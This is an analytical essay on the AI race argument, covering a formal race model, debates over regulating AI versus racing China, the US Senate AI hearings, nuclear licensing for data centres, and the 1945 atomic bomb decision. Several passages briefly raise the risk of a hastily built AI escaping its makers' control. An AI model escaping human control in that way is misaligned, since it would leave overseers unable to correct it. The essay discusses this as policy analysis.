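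### A model of the race

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, researchers on the long-term risks of AI, published a mathematical model of a race in which safety costs speed. They called it "Racing to the Precipice". It has these parts:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.
- Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
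- Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.
- Teams have a level of enmity *e* between 0 and 1. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

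Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so its expected gain is *esδ*/*μ*. But the reduction also lowers its expected payoff by *δ*/*n*, because it had a one in *n* chance of winning anyway and would now be less safe if it did. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

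Now suppose that everyone knows every team's ability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, or overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is the better choice if *es* is greater than *Δ*. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if it keeps its safety level at or below *Δ*/*e*, which may be very low in a close race.

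The table gives the average chance of disaster that follows from these rules when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Everyone knows every ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |

The effect of information surprised the three researchers, but it does not show that secrecy is good policy. The model covers only information about who is ahead, and its teams cannot negotiate, inspect each other's precautions or punish cheating. In the two-laboratory example above, by contrast, information about each other's precautions could keep both laboratories careful.

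The percentages mean little, because the model assumes a single winner, a single round, and that each gain in safety slows a team by a fixed amount. The more useful lesson is that a team well ahead can be careful and still win. If enmity is below 1, it can even slow down by more than its lead, because the second team would rather see a safe winner than take the risk of overtaking. This is a respectable argument for staying ahead, provided that the leader uses its lead to improve safety.

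### Giving up regulation to win

The *race argument* is that a rival's progress makes it too dangerous to slow down or add safeguards. The Pentagon uses it in its 2026 AI strategy, and so do companies that want lighter rules. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and argued that state-level AI laws could undermine national security.

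Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy that follows from this the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this policy, every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight, so a state should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

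1. **Durable lead.** A burst of speed produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. **Low drag.** Safety rules slow development enough to matter in the race. (The name is confusing, since the assumption is that rules cause a lot of drag.)
3. **Net strategic benefit.** Getting there first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

He cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten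 times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

Abiri attributes competitors' ability to catch up to falling costs, open publication, leaks and researchers who change employers. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched an OpenAI model after a training run that reportedly cost $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. Abiri notes that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

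These numbers show that Chinese companies could match particular American results quickly, but they are weaker evidence that the American lead was about to disappear. By the end of 2024, the best models from both countries scored near the maximum on MMLU, which left little room for a gap. A small difference in scores can also reflect a long delay. And if American companies produced a better model every few months and Chinese companies always took six months to match it, the United States would stay six months ahead even though no single advantage lasted.

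Abiri's comparison ends in February 2025. In September 2026, Donald Trump said "We are leading China, and all others", in a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assumed an American lead in a published proposal to slow AI development. If they are right, China had not taken the lead by then, despite the narrow gap in early 2025. But both men have an interest in the matter, and neither statement is a measurement. Scores from 2026 alone would not settle the question either. A better test would be to count the months Chinese models took to match each major American advance since 2025, and check whether the delay was growing or shrinking.

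Abiri collects cases to show that regulation need not slow innovation. The UK's financial regulator lets firms try new products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. Abiri also grants that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

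Safety rules could still slow an AI company down. The sandbox and the faster drug reviews were improvements on older, slower regulation, so they provide little evidence of how fast the firms would have moved with no regulation. Abiri's best evidence comes from China, which has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. The internet company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. An American company that faces such a delay may therefore be competing against companies that face one too. But the same case shows that regulation can delay a product by six months, and Abiri himself says that leads last for months. His arguments against the first two assumptions are in tension, because a small delay is more likely to erase a short lead.

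The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Abiri argues that fewer safeguards would bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that no state could control. If capabilities spread within months, a country that builds a dangerous system without safeguards also ends up supplying it to its enemies. For example, Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and other developers soon built many versions of it.

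He concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. This matters for AGI, because he calls the advantage of deploying it first "potentially irreversible". If that is right, a lead of a few months could be enough to win permanently, and the speed at which rivals copy ordinary chatbots would be weak evidence about the value of deploying AGI first. His argument that a hurried system might escape its makers' control would still apply, because it does not depend on how long leads last.

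### When the rival is worse

The strongest defence of racing is that a country that holds back may hand power to a worse one. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he made a more detailed case in his September 2026 essay, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He says those projects would run risks that American companies are careful to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

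In the grid example, a hostile government's system may do harm by working as intended, so suppose that B's chance of causing serious harm is 20 per cent instead of 5, while A's stays at 4. The break-even point for abstaining falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The delay that looked attractive before now carries an 11 per cent chance of serious harm (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2), and A should delay only if the chance that B deploys first is below about 11 per cent. Anyone who thinks the rival is five times as dangerous can reasonably reject restraint that would be sensible against a normal competitor.

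But the calculation still depends on A's deployment keeping B out. American AI does not stop China from building its own. If both countries deploy, the American system helps only to the extent that it deters or blocks Chinese misuse, or otherwise changes what China does. Drones that can shoot down other drones might do that, but it is less obvious how releasing a chatbot with less testing would.

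Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that "a lead in AI" is too vague to support the rest of Amodei's argument. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and working systems in its schools and hospitals. For a lead to matter militarily, he argues, one side must be able to do something at scale that the other cannot counter, and keep that advantage long enough to use it. This is a good objection to general talk of losing the race, and a defender could answer it by saying which capability they mean.

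Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency, for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. The charge is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei mentions the risk of losing control before he turns to what China could do if it kept control of its AI. However, Amodei doesn't support his claim there that American companies are preventing that risk.

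Amodei's limit, that a leader can slow down only by the amount of its lead, is also close to the worst case in the race model, where enmity is 1. With less enmity, the leader could slow down further because the rival would have its own reasons not to overtake recklessly. Amodei could reply that China might rush because it underestimates the danger, not because it hates to lose. Evidence about the danger would then be worth sharing with China, even during a race.

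Abiri discusses two further defences. The first is that researchers may need access to the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, so rules that delay those systems could also delay safety research. He replies that regulated research can still progress, as recombinant DNA research did after 1975, when biologists who had paused some experiments met at Asilomar in California and agreed on strict containment rules. The second, which he takes from Bostrom, is that a leader in capabilities gains a growing advantage while its safety discoveries spread to everyone. A country that slows down would lose ground without making its rivals safer. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear and chemical weapons gave lasting advantages to the states that followed them. This does not address the point about growing advantages, because a chemical weapon cannot help design a better one.

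### Whether there is a race

Some critics reject the premise that AI competition is an arms race. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, wrote in 2021 that it is "much more accurately described as a security dilemma". He still thought the competition could do harm. But seeing it as a security dilemma means each side can ask which of its own actions frighten the other, rather than who is winning.

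Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. As Abiri reports, he disputes in particular the claim that China lets its companies develop AI without restraint. He describes China's 2023 rules as "quite heavy-handed" and notes that some analysts in China thought they might slow Chinese firms more than Western ones.

The evidence on China is mixed. China's final AI rules dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in AI, and in April 2025 he called it a strategic technology while warning of unprecedented risks. Abiri admits that the government's deliberations are closed to outsiders, who must infer its aims from speeches and successive drafts of rules.

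Much of the disagreement goes away once people say what the race is for. The United States and China are clearly competing over AI products, chips and military uses. It is much less clear that both are racing to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If so, the claim that China will build superintelligence anyway has much less support than the claim that it will build better drones.

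They add that a race can have at most one winner, which may not be the United States, and that an American sprint could provoke the Chinese sprint it was meant to beat. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which says that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anyone who uses the race argument to justify going faster has to count that risk too, and it grows with the lead they hope to gain.

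## How alternatives drop out of civilian decisions

A hospital board can compare a chatbot with a telephone line staffed by nurses only if somebody suggests the telephone line. Suppose the board invites two suppliers but no nurses to a meeting about medical chatbots, and its briefing paper compares only the suppliers' products. When a member asks about hiring nurses instead, the chair wants proof that a telephone line would keep patients from leaving, though nobody has asked the suppliers to prove that a chatbot would. Another member says that hiring is unrealistic, and the board moves on. The chatbot may well be the better choice, but the board hasn't compared it with the telephone line. The guest list, the briefing paper, the chair's demand for proof and the second member's forecast all helped exclude that alternative.

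Public bodies leave better records than hospital boards do of how alternatives drop out of decisions. Leach, who studied the US Senate's AI hearings, argues that alternatives dropped out there in much the same way.

### Six hearings in the Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee chaired by Senator Blumenthal held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI", with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach recorded each witness's employer and the interest they represented, then sorted passages of one to six lines into broad themes while noting which shared understandings of AI came up. She found three: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies were building it in the nation's interest. In her view, industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators adopted them, which made other ways of governing AI look infeasible or even un-American.

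Leach's method can show that people expressed an idea, but not how common or influential it was. She quotes passages she considers representative and does not count those that support or contradict each theme. She also set out to find ideas that rest on faith in progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, so it is less surprising that she found them. She has no comparison group either, and senators discussing medicines or aircraft might talk just as much about benefits and American leadership.

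The "genie" remarks show how hard it is to prove influence. Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor as Dally. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Booker also supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the May hearing, so he evidently thought that a government could regulate AI even though it could not put the genie back.

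### Who was in the room

Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, or about 63 per cent, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. It labels eight of them (38 per cent) only as tech industry. Counting three more with both an industry label and another, such as academia, brings the total to 11 (52 per cent). Adding two people who used to work in the industry makes 13 (62 per cent).

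The higher figures include some critics among the industry voices. Gary Marcus, a professor who has also founded AI companies, said at the May hearing that nobody yet knew whether the benefits of AI would outweigh the risks, according to Justin Hendrix's 2023 transcript for the website Tech Policy Press.

The companies also disagreed with each other, and their executives put several different policies before the senators. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that the government might license and test powerful models. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the official record of the September 2023 hearing, Microsoft's president Brad Smith asks for an independent agency and licences for advanced models. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules only for particular uses of AI and, as PBS reported, disagreed with proposals from Altman and Marcus.

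We learn more from who is missing among the witnesses than from the percentages. Blumenthal said in May that his biggest nightmare was perhaps the loss of huge numbers of jobs, but Leach's list of witnesses includes nobody from a trade union. *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing, does include letters from the campaign group Public Knowledge and from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff at Google's parent company. But someone who sends a letter can't answer a senator's question or object when a witness leaves out an option.

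### Which choices people named

As Leach recounts it, Altman described two ways to introduce powerful AI. OpenAI could give people and institutions time to adjust to the technology, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because the company builds and releases the system in both cases. A legislature could also consider slower development, release to a few users, or no release until a system had passed a test.

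Her criticism is right about the comparison but unfair to Altman's testimony as a whole. In his opening statement he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level, and an authority that grants licences can refuse them. He also said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, so he clearly knew that a company could wait. The two-way choice is a reasonable defence of releasing AI gradually, and would mislead only a listener who thought it covered every option.

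A speaker at a House of Representatives hearing left out more alternatives. The speaker approved of how President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt mostly with specific high-risk uses and not with the technology itself. The speaker said that the genie was out of the bottle and that suppressing core AI innovation in the United States would not stop China. That may be true, but governments can do many things to a technology short of suppressing it. The same order required companies to tell the government about powerful new systems and share their safety test results. The speaker had just mentioned this requirement and called the powers behind it extraordinary.

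### Who had to prove what

Witnesses who promised benefits from AI rarely had to support their claims. In May, Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that OpenAI's current systems could not. At the second hearing, in July, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example, without Altman's qualification. Leach found that senators often dropped such qualifications.

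At the July hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that artificial general intelligence would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. Leach notes that Russell didn't explain where the figure came from. People could use a number this large to reject almost any argument for caution. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing $14 quadrillion is an expected loss of $14 billion, and few safety rules could be shown to have a benefit that large. Russell did not reason this way. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and a person who fears that AI could escape human control also has to count the chance that haste would destroy that value.

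Companies have since used promised cures to support particular policies. According to the AI Now Institute, Google began its March 2025 recommendations to the Trump administration with AI's potential to revolutionise health care, then asked the federal government to override state AI laws and provide more energy for data centres. AI Now accepts that AI can help cancer research, but disputes that such progress requires the unrestrained growth of the largest companies. Google's argument also depends on the claim that state AI laws would hold up medical research, and Google should have to show this. Otherwise, the states would have to prove that their laws will not delay cures that have yet to be found.

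### Calling an option unrealistic

Two of the three witnesses at the July hearing, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter, which asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the AI industry to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

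The senator was right that the laboratories would not pause as the letter asked. But a senator who makes this forecast is partly predicting what he and his colleagues will do. A speaker who rules out an option may also mean that it is technically impossible, too expensive, or short of votes, and it helps to ask which. Laboratories could certainly have stopped their training runs, so a pause was technically possible. Bengio and Russell were there to answer questions about its cost and enforcement. If it lacked votes, the senator, as chairman of the subcommittee, was one of the few people who could try to gather them.

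Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, because companies called AI inevitable while warning that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims can be true if strict American rules would push development abroad. But then it would be inevitable only that AI is developed somewhere, and the senators still had a choice about what happened in the United States.

### What Congress did next

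According to Leach, neither Blumenthal nor Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI down or limit the companies' power. This is hard to reconcile with the framework that Blumenthal published with Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican. They proposed licences for companies that develop high-risk AI and an independent body to enforce the law. They also wanted companies to disclose their models' limits and people to be able to sue over harm. Blumenthal had already said in May that some uses of AI were so risky that the government should restrict or even ban them.

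Congress's failure to enact the framework fits Leach's argument better, but Congress is slow with other technologies too. Senator Dick Durbin told the May hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down", and that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without its attention. Beliefs about AI may therefore have had little to do with the framework's failure.

A clearer test came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, taking away an option they were already using. Supporters argued that American companies could not stay ahead of China while obeying fifty different sets of rules. Nobody had to show that any particular law did harm, and the ban would have covered laws not yet written. It would also have applied during the technology's early years, when, according to Winner,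 people have the most freedom to shape it.

The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. All 11 senators who had sat on Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 voted to remove it, so whatever they had heard about inevitability, they were still willing to defend the states' power to regulate. Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, because some who had wanted a moratorium changed sides once it was clearly going to lose. Keeping a power that states already have is also easier than creating a new federal one. The dispute continued, with California enacting a law on frontier models in September 2025 and President Trump telling the Justice Department in December to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court.

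### Inevitability in manifestos and national strategies

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for inevitability claims outside Congress. Their paper, *The Stories We Govern By*, compares manifestos by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on AI's present harms. They conclude that all three schools of thought treat AI's path as fixed and so narrow the debate. People worried about extinction push for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms regard reform as futile.

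Their own account of the manifestos does not fully support this. They describe MIRI as calling for an international effort to halt AI development or strictly regulate it, and DAIR as saying that people can refuse harmful systems. These texts include options that rarely came up in the Senate. The comparison also can't show what most members of each school think, because it uses only one text per school.

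Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), as summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they imagined different futures for it and the countries developed it along different paths. Governments that present AI as inevitable can therefore still choose different policies. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a lock-in effect, in which a government's early statements about AI make it harder to change course because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

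Oldenburg and Papyshev also report Bakiner's 2023 analysis of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. The respondents disagreed about how far the law could or should guide technology. The EU later banned a few uses of AI, though this doesn't prove that wider consultation produces stricter law.

The largest of these studies, *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2024), analysed more than 1,200 items, including company statements, policy briefs and media stories. It concludes that inevitability talk limits people's imagination and their material possibilities. It is also the hardest of the studies to assess, because the conference abstract gives no counts or coding scheme. It is therefore much better evidence that this language exists than that it has these effects.

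### England's exam grades in 2020

Cases where people later used an alternative help show whether it was really unavailable. In 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Schools sent the exam regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils. Ofqual then adjusted the grades with a statistical formula, which was much simpler than modern AI. In larger classes the formula did not use the predicted grades, but assigned grades by rank, based on the school's results in previous years and on how the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams. Pupils in very small classes kept their predicted grades.

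The government and Ofqual said the adjustment was necessary because many teachers would grade too generously, and some more generously than others. On 11 August Scotland dropped a similar adjustment and went back to teachers' grades, but the English education secretary, Gavin Williamson, refused to do the same. Two days later, pupils in England learned that the formula had lowered almost 40 per cent of the A-level grades their teachers had given them. After four days of protests, the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade, or the formula's grade if that was higher.

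Grades could therefore be awarded without the adjustment. But Ofqual was right that the alternative would inflate them. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. The government had to choose between grades that were too generous and grades that took too little account of each pupil's own work. It could change its mind quickly only because schools had already supplied the teachers' grades.

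The other options were gone months earlier. Ofqual's chairman, Roger Taylor, told members of parliament in September that the regulator had first advised holding exams with pupils spaced apart or, failing that, delaying them. By the time the formula's results came out, it was too late to hold exams before the university year began.

### Reactors for data centres

AI's power needs have become an argument for licensing nuclear reactors faster. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) write that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor produces up to about one gigawatt, and nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years. In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders to speed up these projects. In one, he invoked "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence". In another, he told the Nuclear Regulatory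 Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, to decide any application for a new reactor within 18 months.

Faster licences could hardly deliver the power by 2028. A company that applied on the day of the order would have its answer in November 2026, leaving about two years to build the reactor. The orders' target was only to have ten large reactors *under construction* by 2030, along with five gigawatts of extra output from existing plants. Tech Brew quotes former NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko as saying that nuclear power is too expensive and "takes too long to deploy". AI's immediate need for power is therefore a poor reason to shorten safety reviews. Its needs in the 2040s would be a better reason, but they would not require such a hurry.

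Supporters of nuclear power reply that data centres need clean, reliable electricity. The energy analyst Josiah Neeley says in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) that many data-centre companies would pay extra for power from small modular reactors. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* suggests hybrid systems using solar and wind as an alternative, but says the Trump administration has taken a range of actions against renewables. If so, the government has itself made nuclear power look more necessary than it was. Solar and wind would still need storage or backup to match a reactor's steady output. Another option is to build data centres more slowly, but AI companies have little reason to suggest it.

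There is a good case for faster licensing that does not depend on AI. Reason describes a small-reactor project whose projected costs rose from about $60 to $90 per megawatt-hour while it waited for federal approval. Customers withdrew, and the project ended in 2023, the same year the approval came. Reason attributes the rise partly to inflation and financing costs, so a quicker decision would have prevented only some of it. Congress had also wanted reform for years, so AI's demand for power can't explain every change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new rules for advanced reactors go back to a 2019 law, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) cites a 2024 law as well as Trump's order.

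Some later changes affect who can raise objections. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. The NRC had also proposed limits on representation by non-lawyers but dropped the idea. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC also narrowed the work of its expert committee on reactor safety that month. The committee would no longer automatically receive licence renewal applications, and would lose its right to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The NRC says this lets the experts concentrate on new and important safety issues. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

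The NRC also decided to let applicants reuse safety data from reactors tested by the energy and defence departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes comments from opponents who worried that this would bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently, and added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards would not change. That is a real concession, but independent review also requires experienced staff, and an NRC commissioner told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people.

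The dispute over radiation doses depends on who bears the burden of proof. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that nuclear operators must stay below fixed limits and also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. Guerra and Khlaaf report that Trump's order called ALARA and the model behind it unscientific but offered no scientifically supported replacement. Researchers find it hard to tell whether very low doses cause cancer, so whichever side has to prove its case will probably lose, whether that means defenders of the rule proving harm or opponents proving safety. The NRC has proposed dropping ALARA, and *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in late August that the agency was getting ready to do so.

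People who live near the proposed plants may still make refusal an option again. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities will not agree to host reactors if they have to bear all the risks.

### A patient with no treatment left

Sometimes the usual alternatives really have run out. The AI Now Institute doubts most claims about AI's benefits but accepts that machine learning can help scientists find new uses for existing medicines. It cites a *New York Times* article of March 2025 about a man with a rare blood disorder. He had become too ill for a stem cell transplant, and the only decision left seemed to be whether he would die at home or in hospital. A doctor in Philadelphia then suggested a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids that an AI model had proposed and nobody had tested on the disorder. The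 man responded within a week, became well enough for a transplant after four months, and went into remission.

In this case, doctors who knew the usual treatments, not a company selling the model, claimed that nothing else would work. Their claim concerned one patient at one time, and another doctor judged the model's suggestion before anyone acted on it. The story doesn't prove that the AI was indispensable, because a specialist might have thought of the same drugs. It also doesn't show how often the model is right, since newspapers seldom report suggestions that fail. But trying an untested treatment was reasonable when the alternative was almost certain death. The hospital board could not use the same argument for its chatbot, because it could still hire nurses to answer the telephone.

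## Military decisions presented as having no alternative

Commanders, like the doctors in that case, sometimes say they have run out of other options. But when a commander is wrong, the people who suffer are often enemy civilians or junior soldiers who had no say in the decision. Lawyers have therefore had to settle how far a lack of options can excuse a commander's decision.

### What military necessity permits

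*Military necessity* is the principle in the law of war that lets armed forces do what is needed to defeat an enemy, as long as the law does not forbid it. Francis Lieber, a jurist who wrote rules of conduct for the Union army in the American Civil War, defined it in 1863 as covering measures that were both indispensable for securing the ends of the war and lawful. Suppose a patrol behind enemy lines captures ten soldiers and can't escape while guarding them. Killing them would be a crime even if the patrol had no other way to get home, because the law forbids killing prisoners.

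Some German military writers of the nineteenth century held that extreme necessity overrides the laws of war, a doctrine they called *Kriegsräson*. American judges at Nuremberg rejected it in 1948 in the Hostages Trial of German generals, ruling that armies must follow the rules even if this means losing a battle or a war. If an army could drop the rules whenever its position was desperate, they would hardly bind it.

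A few rules do contain an exception for necessity. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for example, forbid armies to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. One of the generals, Lothar Rendulic, relied on this exception. In the autumn of 1944 he had ordered his troops to lay waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated from Soviet forces. The pursuit he feared did not come, but the judges acquitted him on this charge because, from what he knew at the time, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary. (They convicted him of other crimes.) This test allows for honest mistakes, but the judges had in mind a commander who had considered his options, which someone who looked at only one plan has not done.

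Attackers have to aim at military targets, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified, requires attackers who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Planners can follow that rule only if they compare options.

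The principle of military necessity covers the use of force in war, not the buying of equipment. A defence minister who says the army needs a certain AI model by next month may be right, but the principle does not strengthen his claim, which is an ordinary claim that something is indispensable.

### The atomic bomb in 1945

In the spring of 1945 the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic weapons. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning. Its scientific panel, made up of Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 16 June that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

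The word "acceptable" makes this a judgment about which consequences were tolerable. The four physicists knew of alternatives and told the committee that their colleagues disagreed about them. They also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Oppenheimer later said that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan and had assumed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. Their claim that the bomb was indispensable therefore rested partly on an inevitability claim they had not checked.

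A group of scientists at the University of Chicago, led by James Franck, had proposed one alternative in writing five days earlier. The Franck Report recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists were mainly worried about what would happen after the war. They expected a nuclear arms race, and thought the United States would lose the trust it needed to negotiate international control if it made a surprise attack on Japan. They did not rule out using the bomb on Japan later, after an ultimatum and with the approval of other nations.

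Compton passed the report on with a note objecting that it left out the lives the bomb might save. Over lunch on 31 May, committee members had already discussed a demonstration and raised practical objections, such as that the bomb might fail or that the Japanese might move prisoners of war to the site. These were good objections, especially as the United States would have only a couple of bombs by early August. But the panel mostly judged the demonstration by whether it would end the war, whereas Franck's group had proposed it mainly to prevent the next war. The panel also thought military use would improve international prospects in the longer term, but gave this view only one sentence.

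Another option was to warn Japan. Ralph Bard, a member of the Interim Committee, had second thoughts and asked on 27 June for a warning two or three days before the attack. The Allies threatened "prompt and utter destruction" in their Potsdam Declaration of 26 July but did not mention an atomic bomb.

The proposal to change the surrender terms got further. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, urged President Truman in late May to tell Japan it could keep its emperor. Stimson proposed something similar on 2 July. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state the next day, opposed the assurance, and the Potsdam Declaration left it out. After two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, Japan offered to surrender if the emperor kept his powers. The Allies replied that he would be subject to their commander, and eventually left him on the throne.

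The United States could also have waited. Its forces were not due to invade Japan until 1 November, 87 days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and Stalin had promised to join the war in the meantime. Waiting would have done harm too, because American aircraft were burning Japanese cities, the blockade was causing hunger, and many people were dying under Japanese occupation elsewhere in Asia.

Stimson defended the decision in a 1947 magazine article as the "least abhorrent choice", and wrote that an invasion might have cost over a million American casualties. Historians have disputed this ever since:

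- Gar Alperovitz argues that American leaders had good reason to think that new terms and Soviet entry would end the war, and used the bomb partly to strengthen their hand against the Soviet Union.
- Richard Frank replies that intercepted Japanese messages show a government preparing for a decisive battle, and that a promise about the emperor would not have been enough.
- Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender.
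- Barton Bernstein argues that American leaders did not look for ways to avoid using the bomb, because they saw no reason to avoid it.

Frank may well be right that none of the alternatives would have ended the war quickly, and his argument is serious for anyone who counts the deaths in occupied Asia. But it compares options that the officials of 1945 did not compare. If Bernstein is right, they treated blockade, bombing, Soviet entry and the atomic bomb as things to do together, so they never had to choose between them.

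Nagasaki is a clearer case. The order of 25 July required the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, and the second fell three days after the first. Even if the first bomb was necessary, it does not follow that the second was, or that three days gave Japan enough time to respond. Extending the argument to the second bomb was a scope shift, and under the order nobody had to defend it.

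### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), signed a memorandum to senior leaders setting out an AI strategy. In it he describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" and tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

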